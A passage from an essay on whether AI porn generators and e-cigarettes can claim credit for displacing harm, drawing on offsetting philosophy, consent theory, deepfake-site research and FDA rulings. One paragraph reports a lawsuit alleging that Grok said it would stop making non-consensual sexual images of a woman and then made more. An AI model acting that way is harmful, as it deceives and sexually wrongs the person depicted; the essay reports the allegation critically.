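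If regulators allow the product, they fail to prevent deepfakes, and if they ban it, they fail to prevent coerced filming. The distinction between doing harm and failing to prevent it therefore gives them less reason than companies to favour the deepfake's victim, although a regulator who licensed the product would share some responsibility for what users did with it.

### When the same people bear the risk and get the benefit

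Philosophers have worked out much of this argument while debating carbon offsets, such as paying for trees that absorb as much carbon as a flight emits. *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, by Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity, simplifies the problem to motor boats that release a toxin into a river, endangering people downstream. Meg runs an extractor that removes as much toxin from the river as her boat releases, so she leaves everyone's risk unchanged. Greg uses the same river but runs his extractor on another, which raises the risk for one town and lowers it for a different town. Barry and Cullity doubt that he can justify this to the people he endangers.

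On this view, risk depends on each person's *prospect*, meaning the harms that person might suffer and how likely they are, given the evidence that the person acting should have. Suppose someone is about to draw one of a hundred numbered balls from a bag to decide which of a hundred people will suffer a harm. Shaking the bag first has a 99% chance of changing who suffers, but everyone's chance of being harmed remains 1%, so shaking it imposes no risk.

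An AI generator could reduce the overall risk to some of the people it endangers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 adult performers each face a 2% yearly chance of coercion on set. The generator cuts this to 1% but adds a 0.5% chance of an equally harmful deepfake, so each performer's total risk falls to about 1.5%. Suppose also that 40,000 teachers, who had almost no chance of being coerced by a producer, now each face a 0.1% yearly chance that a pupil will make a deepfake of them. On balance, the generator prevents about 50 harms a year among the performers and adds about 40 among the teachers. Total harm falls, but four-fifths of these people face a higher risk than before. The teachers are in the same position as the town that Greg endangers.

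John, Askell and Wilkinson argue in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting* that carbon offsets are more like Greg's extractor than Meg's. Weather is chaotic, so emitting carbon in one place and absorbing it in another changes where storms form, and some people die who would otherwise have lived. Barry and Cullity answer this kind of objection by saying that nobody can tell in advance who those people will be, so offsetting is like shaking the bag.

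John and colleagues think an act can be wrong even if it leaves everyone's overall risk unchanged. They imagine a mercenary who fires into the air so that the bullets will kill several people in a crowd, then regrets it and throws in a bulletproof vest. The vest lowers each person's risk by as much as the bullets raised it, yet she still seems to have acted terribly. However, the mercenary aims to kill. A user who makes a deepfake of a colleague also targets a victim, whereas a developer usually has no particular victim in mind. The argument that nobody's overall risk has increased might therefore help to excuse the developer, but not that user.

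Elson (2024), in *Carbon offsets and shifting harms*, defends carbon offsetting by arguing that shifting harm from some people to others is not unjust if the total does not rise. Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms*, replies that the delay before an offset takes effect can raise the risk, and that not emitting is a defensible default in any case.

Barry and Cullity accept that delay matters but calculate that its effect is tiny for carbon, which stays in the atmosphere for more than a thousand years. With an average delay of one year, about a thousandth of the expected harm of a lifetime's emissions remains, or four hours of lost life instead of six months. AI products have much shorter lives. If users abandon a generator after two years, and producers take two years to cut their filming, the deepfakes appear during those two years and the benefit comes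 afterwards, probably to different women.

### Credit for stopping someone else's wrong

A boater could also offset harm by paying a neighbour to stay at home. Barry and Cullity call this *forestalling*, and they call removing toxin from the river *sequestering*. A displacement credit is closer to forestalling, because the company leads other people to do less harm rather than undoing harm.

Barry and Cullity think that forestalling generally cannot justify imposing a risk. Berkey explains in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* that they require a person's actions to add no excessive risk compared with any of several baselines. One baseline is the world without those actions, and another includes whatever the person already had a duty to do. If a town has paid a man to extract toxin, he cannot count that work as offsetting the risk from his own boating. By the same reasoning,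 an adult site that must delete coerced videos anyway cannot count those deletions as offsetting the risk from launching an AI generator.

The most demanding baseline also excludes the neighbour's pollution. A boater who pays his neighbour to stay at home and then goes out himself has added a full dose of toxin compared with a river that neither man has polluted. For AI video, the equivalent baseline is a world with neither the product nor the coerced filming it replaces. The product then gets no credit for the harm it displaces, so one that adds 2,000 points of harm and displaces 3,000 counts as adding 2,000.

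Berkey thinks this is too strict and gives an example. A river already holds 1,000 units of toxin, and a boater who will add 100 more has $100 to spend on offsets. Extraction costs $1 a unit, and a neighbour who also plans to add 100 units will stay at home for $50. If the boater spends everything on extraction, the neighbour goes out as well and the river ends up with 1,100 units. If the boater pays the neighbour and spends the other $50 on extraction, the river ends up with 1,050. People downstream would prefer 1,050, but Barry and Cullity's test permits only the plan that leaves 1,100.

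Berkey would not let the boater pay the neighbour and keep the remaining $50, because one person's intended wrongdoing should not make it cheaper for someone else to impose a risk. The boater must spend at least what full extraction would cost. If extraction is impossible, paying the neighbour does not justify the trip.

These conditions would be hard for an AI company to meet. A company that appeals to displacement relies on the wrongdoing of coercive producers to justify its product, and it earns money from that product instead of paying for an offset. On Berkey's reasoning, it would have to spend at least as much as it would cost to remove the harm its product adds, for example by finding and taking down deepfakes. Where nobody can remove the harm, as when copies of an image have spread too widely to take down, displacement would not justify that harm.

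### The victim's complaint survives a better total

Foerster would not strictly call displacement an offset, because an offset is a good deed that someone could do without the bad one. Jeff could give $200 to charity and also stop eating meat. Foerster contrasts this with someone who has to step on a stranger's foot to reach five people in danger. John and colleagues similarly suspect that someone who can achieve a benefit only through a harmful act is choosing the lesser evil, not offsetting. Displacement can justify harm as a lesser evil only if the benefit requires the harm.

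Harm spared to some people often should not be allowed to offset harm done to others. In a hypothetical case, a developer could release a generator that makes sexual images of anyone, or one with a filter that blocks images of real people. The filter drives away some users, who go back to older material.

| Option | Harm added | Harm displaced | Net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No product | 0 | 0 | 0 |
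| Generator without a filter | 2,000 | 3,000 | −1,000 |
| Generator with a filter | 500 | 2,700 | −2,200 |

Even someone who cares only about the total should reject the unfiltered generator if the filtered one is available. The developer might reply that it would never release the filtered version because it would lose money. Foerster notes that this reasoning holds under actualism, a form of consequentialism that compares an action with what the person would actually have done otherwise. Critics sometimes cite this as a reason to reject actualism, since it lets people excuse a harm by pointing to their own unwillingness to avoid it. *Carbon Offsetting* (2024) reaches the related conclusion that people should offset their emissions, but that avoiding them is morally better.

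A greater benefit may outweigh a truly unavoidable harm and still leave the victim with a complaint. John and colleagues imagine Hiroki, who drops a brick on Gemma's foot. Paying her hospital bills does not undo the wrong, though refusing to pay might be a further wrong. If Hiroki instead gives the money to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet, Gemma gets nothing. A displacement credit is like that donation. A company that earns one still owes the woman in the deepfake whatever help and compensation it owed her before.

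John and colleagues also argue that anyone who accepts offsets of this sort will have trouble setting a limit. If benefits to strangers can make one wrong permissible, they should be able to do the same for a slightly worse wrong, and so on. The sequence ends with an arsonist who burns down a house with a family of six inside and offsets the harm by paying for fire safety elsewhere. Anyone who wants to stop earlier needs a sharp cut-off between two wrongs that are almost equally serious, which John and colleagues consider implausible.

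Consent may provide a less arbitrary cut-off. A studio does not need its rivals' consent to compete with them, even if they lose money, but nobody may film a woman having sex without her consent.

### A video that shows nobody real

Suppose a developer trains a generator only on footage whose performers agreed to that use, and its output resembles no real person. A viewer watches one of its videos instead of one whose performer was coerced, and this helps spare a performer.

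Nobody else is injured in exchange for the performer's escape, so the objections about separate lives and rights do not apply. Someone who agrees with Nozick has no reason to refuse credit for the harm spared. Because no harm is added, the break-even rate is zero, and any displacement of harmful material is an improvement. The assessor still has to show that the displacement happened.

This verdict covers the video, but not necessarily the software that made it. If the same generator also makes deepfakes, an assessor cannot judge it by its most innocent use. Willing performers may also lose work. An assessor should record that loss, though performers usually have no right to stop rivals from offering customers something else.

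### A deepfake of a real woman

Suppose a man makes a deepfake of a colleague instead of watching a coerced video. If many users did the same, coerced filming might fall, but the colleague still has a complaint. *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* (Benn, 2025) explains that complaint without relying on any claim about harm.

Benn begins with ordinary recordings. A couple who willingly have sex in a rented flat have not agreed to be filmed by a hidden camera, so making a sexual image requires separate consent. Benn then argues that an image can be "of" someone because it looks like her or because it has a *material connection* to her, meaning that it derives from a photograph of her. A deepfake usually meets both conditions, so making one without consent wrongs the person depicted, even if the maker never shows it to anyone.

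If the colleague never finds out about the deepfake, an assessor who counts only harm might score it at close to zero, and the displaced harm would then look like a pure gain. On Benn's account, the colleague has a claim against the maker whatever the score, and a harm total doesn't cover that claim.

Räsänen (2026), in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn*, argues that people cannot consistently accept online sex work and also judge sexual deepfakes to be worse than other deepfakes. Suppose Alex shares a sexual deepfake of Bella, and Charlie shares a non-sexual deepfake of Diane. Most people think Alex has done something worse. Neither woman consented, so lack of consent cannot explain the difference, and the explanation must be that sex is special. But if sex is special because it should be private and intimate, selling sexual videos on OnlyFans seems wrong too. If sex is not special, a fake sex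 video is no worse than a fake video of the same woman eating an apple. Räsänen does not defend either conclusion.

One reply is that sex may be special because it matters so much who decides. Reading a woman's diary without permission is worse than reading her shopping list, but she does nothing wrong if she publishes the diary herself. Räsänen considers a similar answer from the philosopher Fiona Woollard, that sexual autonomy is more important than other kinds. Räsänen objects that only the specialness of sex could explain this, which would again count against OnlyFans. But the diary example suggests that control over something can be especially important even when sharing it is permissible. The reply still needs to explain why control over sexual images matters so much.

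An assessor can count the harm without settling this dispute. Räsänen doubts that damage to reputation explains the wrong, partly because such damage depends on other people shaming the victim unjustly. But a woman who loses her job over a deepfake has suffered a loss even if her employer was unfair. An assessor who decided that sex is not special would also have to reconsider the harm of coerced filming, since that harm is partly sexual. Lowering the harm score only for deepfakes would inflate the net benefit.

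### Deepfakes after MrDeepFakes closed

A fictional woman may be no substitute for someone who wants images of a particular person. Two events in 2025 provide evidence on that demand. The US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April, and MrDeepFakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed a week later. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tracked three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. One was the anonymous message board 4chan, and they withheld the names of the other two to avoid sending them visitors. On each site, they compared sections for deepfakes or AI material with a synthetic control made up of other pornographic sections, the same method as in the Rhode Island study.

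Activity did not fall. On one unnamed site, the deepfake section gained about 737 more posts a week than the comparison predicted, and about 111 more newly active contributors. On the other unnamed site, the section for AI-generated material gained about 103 more posts a week. A 4chan board for sexual requests gained about 3,294 more posts a week. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 opening posts on that board and found that 86.1% asked for sexual fakes of real people. Users often described the women as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

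The study is good evidence that deepfake activity persisted, but weaker evidence that the vote and the closure increased it. On the site with the largest deepfake section, the rise began in March, before either event. AI tools were also improving, which could have increased posts in AI sections but not in the comparison sections. On the other unnamed site, posts tagged as fakes or celebrities showed no significant change. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up the removal process that the new law required, so the study could not test that process.

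These users could already find almost any other kind of pornography for free, often on the same site, but they kept asking for pornography of women they knew. Like the deepfakes that Reddit users described, their requests probably expanded the market rather than replacing other pornography. Even an assessor who accepts subtracting harm spared to some from harm done to others would therefore have little to subtract from the harm to these women.

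### A video that depends on a coerced performer's footage

In the last case, the developer trained the generator on recordings of performers whom a producer had deceived, as GirlsDoPorn did. The woman on screen does not exist, and no viewer could recognise any of the performers.

Benn argues that a person keeps her claim even if she is unrecognisable. A blurred photograph of someone's body is still a photograph of her, and editing it does not remove the need for consent. But Benn accepts that if one pixel from a photograph supplies the skin colour in a sexual image, the link to the woman in the photograph may be too weak to require her consent. Benn leaves open how strong the link must be.

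AI training makes the line harder to draw. A generator tuned on twenty videos of one woman may produce something close to an edited recording of her. If she is one of millions of people in the training data, her influence may be closer to the single pixel, so her claim against each new video could weaken as the training set grows. Her more direct complaint is that the developer used a record of her abuse to build a sexual product without asking her, which is true however little of her appears in the output.

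Displacement might help this woman, unlike the colleague in the deepfake, because fewer people would watch the original recordings of her if viewers switched to the synthetic videos. Since the benefit would go to her, it is more like paying Gemma's hospital bills than giving to a charity, but John and colleagues hold that even full compensation does not erase a wrong. Some victims might agree to the use of their footage if it drew viewers away from the originals, and others might find the idea unbearable, so the developer would have to ask them.

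The developer also has the alternative of training on footage whose performers agreed to this use. The lesser-evil argument could apply only if such footage could not produce an adequate substitute, and the developer would have to show that.

### What to record and what to permit

Whether a product reduces harm overall is a separate question from whether releasing it is permissible. The Slate Star Codex blog post *Axiology, Morality, Law* (2017) defines *axiology* as the study of what is good, which it explains as comparing the value of different states of the world. Morality concerns what people ought to do. Someone can accept that a world with a certain product contains less injury and still hold that it would be wrong for the company to release it. Likewise, someone who considers deepfakes inexcusable should not deny that coerced filming fell, if it did.

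An assessor should therefore record displaced harm wherever the evidence supports it, even when the product also wrongs someone. The record should show added and displaced harm separately, and state whether the company could have avoided the added harm and who did not consent. A regulator who adds up harms and one who agrees with Nozick could then use the same record, even if they reach different decisions.

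Critics may worry that officials will allow a product simply because it reduces harm overall. Medical research offers a model for preventing this. An ethics committee weighs a trial's risks against its expected benefits, but the trial normally still needs each participant's consent. A regulator could likewise require consent for sexual images of real people, and use net harm to choose among the products that meet this requirement.

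Some objections to sexual content cannot be counted in a total of harms. Benn lists common arguments against pornography, including that it corrupts viewers, encourages violence against women, or degrades women as a group. The claim about violence is a prediction, so an assessor can look for evidence and enter a figure. But someone may think it wrong to take pleasure in a rape scene even if the scene is invented and no viewer ever hurts anyone. That person is not predicting an injury, so any score would misstate the objection. Many people feel this objection most strongly about AI CSAM that depicts invented children.

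An assessor can only describe such objections in words and leave lawmakers to decide how much they matter. These objections usually apply to the older material as well. A viewer who moves from a filmed rape scene to a synthetic one still enjoys the same thing, so the switch adds nothing to object to. But if the synthetic version attracts people who would never have watched the filmed one, more people enjoy what the critic condemns, even if nobody is hurt.

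## How one regulator counts displaced harm: e-cigarettes in the United States

American law already requires the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to weigh harm spared to some people against harm done to others when it decides whether companies may sell new nicotine products. These include e-cigarettes, which heat a nicotine liquid into vapour instead of burning tobacco. A smoker who switches completely probably avoids much of the harm of smoking, but e-cigarettes also attract teenagers who would otherwise have used no nicotine.

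### The legal test

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 requires the FDA to refuse a new tobacco product unless the company shows that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". As the Fifth Circuit summarised the test in *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026), the FDA must consider the risks and benefits to "the population as a whole", including how likely existing tobacco users are to stop and how likely non-users are to start. Smokers who stop because of the product count toward the displacement credit, and people who start because of it count as market expansion.

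In 2014, when the FDA proposed to regulate e-cigarettes under the Act, it said a product's net effect could be positive if few young people took it up and many smokers quit. The effect could be negative if many young people started, few smokers quit, or many people both smoked and vaped.

In an invented example, a year of smoking does 21 points of harm and a year of vaping does 1. A company launches a new e-cigarette, and four groups change what they use.

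| Group | People | Change in harm per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult smokers who switch completely | 100 | −20 | −2,000 |
| Adult smokers who vape as well as smoke | 200 | +1 | +200 |
| Teenagers who would otherwise have smoked | 30 | −20 | −600 |
| Teenagers who would otherwise have used no nicotine | 1,000 | +1 | +1,000 |

The product reduces harm by 1,400 points a year. If vaping did 3 points of harm instead of 1, the same choices would increase harm by 1,260 points. So the result depends heavily on the long-term harm of vaping, which researchers still know much less about than the harm of smoking.

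Eric Lindblom, writing for Georgetown University's O'Neill Institute in August 2021, argued that the FDA is not allowed to consider only this total. The total counts harm to adults and children alike, but Congress also wanted fewer under-18s to use tobacco products, and Lindblom found no sign that it ranked either aim above the other. In the example, total harm falls but the number of teenage users rises by 1,000. Lindblom thought the FDA could reasonably accept a small rise in youth use in return for a sharp fall in harm, but he found no guidance in the Act for closer cases.

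### What trials and surveys show

Trials support counting the benefit to adult smokers who switch. In a Cochrane review that Nicola Lindson and colleagues updated in 2025, about 10 of every 100 people who tried to quit with nicotine e-cigarettes were not smoking at least six months later, compared with about 6 of every 100 who used patches, gum or other nicotine replacement. In a British trial by Peter Hajek and colleagues (2019), 80% of those who had quit smoking with e-cigarettes were still using them after a year.

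Trials like these enrol people who already smoke, so they cannot show how many non-smokers will start vaping. The FDA relies on surveys for that. An estimated 5.4 million American pupils were vaping in 2019, 2.55 million in 2022 and 1.63 million in 2024, according to the National Youth Tobacco Survey. In the 2025 survey, 59.3% of pupils who vaped used fruit flavours and 15.5% used menthol (Lempert, Glantz and colleagues, 2026, *FDA's draft guidance on the considerations related to youth risk*).

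People disagree about what these numbers mean for flavours. Bentley (2026) concludes in *Flavored vapes and pouches are abundant. Youth use is near record lows* that flavour bans are unnecessary, because youth vaping fell while flavoured products remained widely available. The decline suggests that plentiful flavours alone do not keep youth vaping high. But it cannot show how many teenagers would have vaped without them, and popular flavours may still draw in some who would not otherwise have started.

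Bates, Miller and colleagues (2026) ask in *FDA vape regulation "untethered from reality"* what teenagers who vape would otherwise have done. In 1997, 36.5% of American pupils in their final year of school had smoked in the past month. Youth smoking is now very low, and Bates and colleagues attribute much of the decline to vaping. However, youth smoking had already fallen by about half by 2011, before vaping was common, so vaping can explain only part of it.

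They also quote a 2026 study by Friedman and colleagues that comes close to measuring a displacement rate. When states restricted flavoured e-cigarettes, people bought 11 to 15 more cigarettes for each small pod of nicotine liquid that shops no longer sold. Juul, a leading e-cigarette brand, has described a pod of that size as roughly equal to a pack of 20 cigarettes. On that basis, the displacement rate is between 0.55 and 0.75. Because the study counted sales, it cannot show whether the extra cigarettes went to teenagers or to adults who would have switched to vaping. Its findings are consistent with the studies that Lempert and colleagues cite, which link flavour restrictions to less vaping, because restrictions could reduce vaping and increase smoking at the same time.

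### Tobacco flavour as the baseline

Most of the e-cigarettes the FDA has authorised are tobacco-flavoured, and few teenagers want that flavour. For other flavours, the agency has asked companies to show that their product helps more adult smokers switch or cut down than a tobacco-flavoured one does. Lawyers call this the comparative-efficacy standard. The FDA weighs the extra risk to teenagers from a mango e-cigarette, for example, against the extra benefit to smokers, measuring both relative to a tobacco-flavoured one.

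The Supreme Court considered this approach in April 2025, in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*. The company, which traded as Triton Distribution, had applied to sell sweet-flavoured liquids. The FDA refused because Triton had not supplied strong evidence of an added benefit, such as a randomised trial or a study that followed users over time. Triton argued that the FDA's earlier guidance had led it to expect an easier test. The full Fifth Circuit agreed, saying the agency had sent companies on "a wild goose chase", as Reason reported.

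The justices unanimously overturned that decision. They held that the FDA had not unlawfully changed its position on the evidence it required. American College of Physicians (2026) and other health groups stress that the justices also found comparisons between products consistent with the Act. The justices sent one of Triton's complaints, about marketing plans, back to the lower court. According to Carlton Fields' *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, the FDA had not read companies' plans, for the sake of efficiency, although it had earlier called them critical. The justices did not decide whether the FDA should have invited public comment before adopting its standard.

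In March 2026 the FDA published a draft of more detailed advice, announced in *Flavored Electronic Nicotine Delivery Systems (ENDS) Premarket Applications* (2026). Under the draft, manufacturers must show more added benefit to adults for flavours that pose more risk to young people. The requirement is highest for fruit, candy and dessert flavours and might be lower for flavours such as mint and coffee. To illustrate with invented figures, if 20 of every 100 smokers who try a tobacco-flavoured e-cigarette switch completely, a coffee version might need 22 to switch and a mango version 30. Lempert and colleagues complain that the FDA has not explained how it would calculate the real figures.

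The FDA accepted comments until 11 May. The guidance was still a draft in September, according to Tobacco Law Blog's *Fifth Circuit Finds FDA's Flavored ENDS PMTA Standard Requires Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026). Even a final version would not bind the agency or the companies.

The FDA compares new e-cigarette flavours with tobacco-flavoured e-cigarettes. Smokers can already buy authorised tobacco-flavoured products, so a new flavour should get no credit for people who would have switched to those. A commentary in National Law Review argues that a comparison with cigarettes would be more informative about public health, which would be right if flavoured products were the only alternative to smoking.

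Bates and colleagues' stronger objection is that a trial cannot show how many smokers will want to try a product. Suppose a trial finds no difference between tobacco and mango flavours because one in five smokers who try either one switches completely. If 1,000 smokers would try the tobacco flavour when it was the only one sold, and 3,000 would try one or the other when mango was sold too, selling mango would add 400 switchers. A flavour with wider appeal may also attract more teenagers, so the FDA would need to estimate how many smokers and how many teenagers would try it.

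### The Glas authorisation

On 5 May 2026 the FDA authorised four flavoured e-cigarette pods from Glas, a small company in Los Angeles. Two were menthol, one was mango and one was blueberry. FDA (2026) called the mango and blueberry pods the first e-cigarettes it had authorised in a flavour other than tobacco or menthol.

A buyer has to prove their age with a government identity document and pair the device with a smartphone. The device stops working away from the phone, and the app occasionally uses biometric checks to confirm that the registered user is the one vaping. The FDA also requires Glas to aim its advertising at people aged 21 and over and to report on how well its measures keep young people away.

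Glas had tested whether its flavours helped smokers more than tobacco flavour did. ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a three-month study in which smokers who tried the company's products were much more likely to switch completely. But there was no statistically significant difference between users of the mango and blueberry pods and users of a tobacco-flavoured one. Menthol products from Juul and its rival NJOY had been shown to help smokers more than tobacco flavour did before the FDA authorised them.

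The FDA authorised the Glas pods anyway. It concluded in its decision memo that the locks reduced the risk to young people enough that the flavoured pods "did not need to demonstrate an added adult benefit". This follows from a net assessment, in which a locked mango pod that harms no more teenagers than a tobacco-flavoured pod only has to help smokers equally well. The Associated Press reported that the decision ran counter to the March draft, which set a high bar for fruit flavours, but the two are easier to reconcile than the report suggests. The draft requires less benefit from products that pose less risk, and the FDA also discussed device locks in it.

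The evidence for equal benefit is weaker than it may appear, because a study that finds no significant difference has not shown that two products work equally well. If 25 of 100 people switched with mango and 20 of 100 with tobacco flavour, the gap could easily be chance, but the same percentages in groups of 2,000 would be strong evidence that mango worked better. Tobacco flavour could also be the more effective of the two. The FDA's six-page memo did not give the number of smokers in the study, while its memo on Juul's menthol products was more than 90 pages long and described research on 50,000 people.

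The case for not requiring the benefit therefore depends on the locks. The FDA relied on tests in which most adults completed the age check and young people could not. Those tests show that a teenager would struggle to register a device, but they are weaker evidence about whether a teenager could borrow an adult's device and phone and use them between biometric checks. Lempert and colleagues wrote three days after the Glas decision that nobody had shown such systems to work. They also worried that companies could use the Bluetooth connection to collect private data or to make a device more addictive by adjusting it remotely.

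Other companies are adopting age-verification locks. CBS News' *Juul can sell updated e-cigarette with age-verification system, FDA says* (2026) reports that in August the FDA authorised a new Juul device with optional age verification and with tobacco and menthol cartridges. Juul plans to apply for authorisation of other flavours.

### Objections from both sides

Critics who want tighter rules and critics who want looser ones agree that the FDA has not explained how it trades one group's interests against another's. In October 2021 the agency authorised its first e-cigarette, a tobacco-flavoured product called Vuse. Lindblom, in a second article for the O'Neill Institute, noted that the FDA expected some young people to become addicted to it but did not reveal how much new harm it would accept. The agency also did not estimate the size of the benefit. Lindblom also thought it could have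 avoided some of the harm. For example, its order allowed advertising on television programmes if no more than 15% of the audience was young, so on a programme with 10 million viewers, an advertisement could lawfully reach 1.5 million young people.

Lempert and colleagues, mostly at the University of California, San Francisco, think the draft guidance lets companies manipulate their estimates because it does not explain how to quantify the trade-off. They also dispute that mint, coffee and spice flavours are low-risk. Adolescents may choose coffee flavours to seem older, and they take whatever is available. After the FDA acted against some flavoured e-cigarettes, young people moved to mint and menthol disposables. If adolescents do switch to whatever is available, each flavour's risk depends on which others are on sale, and a ranking based on today's preferences would go out of date once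 the FDA acted on it.

Bates and colleagues think the FDA gives too little weight to adults who smoke. They count 34 adult tobacco and nicotine users for every user under 18, and note that smokers can choose among about 15,000 legal smoking products but only 45 authorised e-cigarettes. They say many adults who quit smoking prefer fruit and dessert flavours, the ones the FDA makes hardest to sell. They think refusing those products keeps some people smoking who would otherwise have stopped, and that the agency should compare the effects on adults and teenagers in years of healthy life. A common measure would make the trade-off visible, but it would not settle Lindblom's point that Congress also wanted fewer young users, however little harm each suffered.

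They also object that the FDA ignores the illegal market in its analysis, which they estimate at 80% or more of American e-cigarette sales. Teenagers can already buy illegal mango e-cigarettes, so an authorised mango product may add less harm than a comparison with tobacco flavour implies. It may also add less benefit for smokers, who can buy the illegal version too. Its main benefit could be that some people switch from an unregulated product to one whose contents the FDA has checked.

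### Disputes over how the FDA made its rule

The Supreme Court had left open whether the FDA could adopt its standard without public comment, and lower courts have since disagreed. On 24 June 2026, in *VDX Distro, Inc. v. FDA* (2026), the Fifth Circuit upheld the agency's refusal to authorise a company's menthol products. The company had called the standard a product rule, which the Act allows the FDA to make only after public comment (Petrikovsky and Hull, 2026, *The Battle over Flavor*). The court called the standard "a balancing test, not a ban". It also held that the agency may pay special attention to particular groups, such as teenagers. The FDA had cited the Glas decision to the court as evidence that it weighed each product individually.

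Eight weeks later, in the *NicQuid* case, a different panel of the same court considered a separate law on how agencies make rules. Internal memos appeared to require reviewers to reject applications that lacked comparative evidence, and the panel concluded that the FDA had in effect made a binding rule without consulting the people it bound. The panel cancelled the refusals and told the FDA to rethink the standard, adopt it after public comment, or find another lawful approach. Nine days earlier, the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had reached the opposite conclusion.

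The *NicQuid* ruling concerns procedure. Keller and Heckman, the law firm that represented the winning companies, acknowledges in *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials, Reinforces APA Limits on Informal Adjudication* that the FDA may still weigh youth risk and compare products, and that the ruling does not authorise any of the products.

The FDA has become less strict about requiring proof before sale. On 8 May it announced that it would not prioritise action against certain unauthorised e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches whose applications were still under review. These products remain illegal to sell. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026) objected in a July lawsuit that the policy lets products popular with young people, including flavoured ones, stay on the market indefinitely.

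### What carries over to AI-generated content

An AI company claiming a displacement credit could follow the FDA's example by naming the group it expects to switch. The agency looks for smokers who stop or sharply reduce their smoking, and does not credit an e-cigarette for appealing to adults in general. Similarly, the makers of an adult video generator would have to identify people who watch material made under coercion and show that they watch much less of it. Viewers who add AI video to their existing habits would be like people who both smoke and vape, and would earn the product little or no credit.

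AI companies could also bear the burden of proof. The FDA refuses an e-cigarette company's application when there is no good evidence that smokers switch. Under the same rule, an AI company without evidence of displacement would receive no credit for it. The Glas decision also suggests that companies can reduce the credit they need by making their products less harmful. A generator that reliably refuses to make sexual images of real people does less harm, so it has to displace less to offset the harm it causes. A regulator would have to test such a filter against people who try to get around it, and should publish more about those tests than the FDA did about Glas's study.

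The Act also lets the FDA withdraw an authorisation if a product is no longer appropriate for the protection of public health, and Glas has to keep reporting data that could reveal a problem. A regulator could do the same with a generator that runs on the company's own servers, but not with one whose weights are public. The regulator would also need to review major updates, because a new version might behave quite differently.

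American law requires no similar review of image or video generators, so nobody has to produce evidence of displacement before release, when a refusal could still prevent harm. Introducing such a review would be difficult because users can turn to foreign websites or run open models at home. Regulators have failed to keep many illegal e-cigarettes off the market, even though these are physical products that have to cross a border.

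Evidence about individuals is also much harder to collect for AI content. In a trial of e-cigarettes, researchers can ask each smoker how many cigarettes they smoke and test their breath for carbon monoxide. For AI content, researchers could use software to record what volunteers watched for three months, with and without access to a generator. That would measure switching between types of video, but the records would not show which performers had been coerced. Researchers would also need data from producers to learn whether filming had fallen.

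## When a displacement claim is an excuse, and what would justify credit

Some makers of AI-generated pornography already claim that it reduces exploitation, though no regulator asks them to show this. Steve Jones, who runs an AI pornography site, asked a Guardian reporter in October 2025 whether people prefer pornography "with a lot of abuse and human trafficking" or would rather talk to an AI. Carrigan, in *The tech bros trying to make a feminist case for AI porn*, also quotes the promise that followed: "You'll never have a human trafficked AI girl." The operator of another site, known as Dreampen, claims that its ultimate goal is to "end human exploitation" in the adult industry, according to Christ Over All's *Why AI Pornography Is Far More Dangerous than Yesterday’s Porn*, a Christian critique.

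Jones is right that nobody can traffic a software character. But trafficking declines only if viewers switch from coerced material to the character and producers then film less of that material, and the promise doesn't address either step. The character may also have been made using images of real victims. Screenshot Media's *AI-generated porn uses pictures of real sexual abuse for its deepfakes* describes a dataset that circulated among makers of deepfake pornography and included images from Czech Casting, a producer that police had accused of human trafficking and rape.

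404 Media's *Aliens and Angel Numbers* reports that Bella French, a former webcam performer who founded the adult platform ManyVids, now aims to "transition one million people out of the adult industry" by using AI to help them sell other things. French calls the industry exploitative. But Luna Sapphire, who has sold on the site since 2015, said that most performers don't want to leave and want to work with less interference. Under French's target, every departure is a success, even when nobody was exploiting the person who left.

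These sellers' claims could be true even though the sellers profit when the public believes them. Companies also profit from vaccines and methadone, and people trust those products because outsiders ran trials and counted deaths. Nobody has done anything similar for AI pornography, and if a study took three years to show that a product never displaced anything, its maker might no longer exist. Alina Mitt of Joi AI, a companion site, told the Guardian that AI products "appear, they burn out and they're replaced by another 10".

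Some of what these sites replace may not be exploitation. According to the web magazine DESIblitz, an advertising executive at Ashley Madison, a dating site known for arranging affairs, also regards AI companions as competitors. A subscriber who leaves Ashley Madison for a chatbot does not reduce harm to any performer.

### Documented harm and conjectured benefit

The harm these products add often has a named victim. In January 2026 Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued over sexual deepfakes of her made with Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI. In an interview that PBS rebroadcast, she said the chatbot's replies had acknowledged that she did not consent and said it would stop, but it then produced more explicit images. Fight the New Drug describes another lawsuit alleging that the defendants trained AI on women's social media photographs, sold sexual images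 through invented influencers and taught others to do the same. Thousands of subscribers allegedly made more than 500,000 images and videos this way.

Courts have not yet decided whether these allegations are true, but a judge can examine the pictures and the company's records. A claim that a generator prevented a coerced filming offers no comparable evidence. This protects the seller, because no performer can come forward to say that the generator failed to prevent her filming. A woman whom traffickers filmed at 14 writes in openDemocracy's *First I was trafficked, then the internet immortalised it* that both the real images and AI deepfakes still follow her. Hers is one account, but the companies claim to act on behalf of people like her, and she doubts that technology will save survivors from further exploitation.

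The difference in evidence does not prove that the conjectured benefit is small. But an assessor who accepts both kinds of claim on the same terms will favour the seller, because a victim has to produce evidence while the seller needs only a plausible story. Two older products show how far a plausible story can be from the truth.

### "Light" cigarettes

In 1967, the US Federal Trade Commission began publishing how much tar and nicotine a machine drew from each brand of cigarette when it took one two-second puff a minute. Manufacturers put tiny holes in the filters so that the machine drew in air along with the smoke. They sold these cigarettes as "light" or "low tar", and worried smokers could switch to them instead of quitting.

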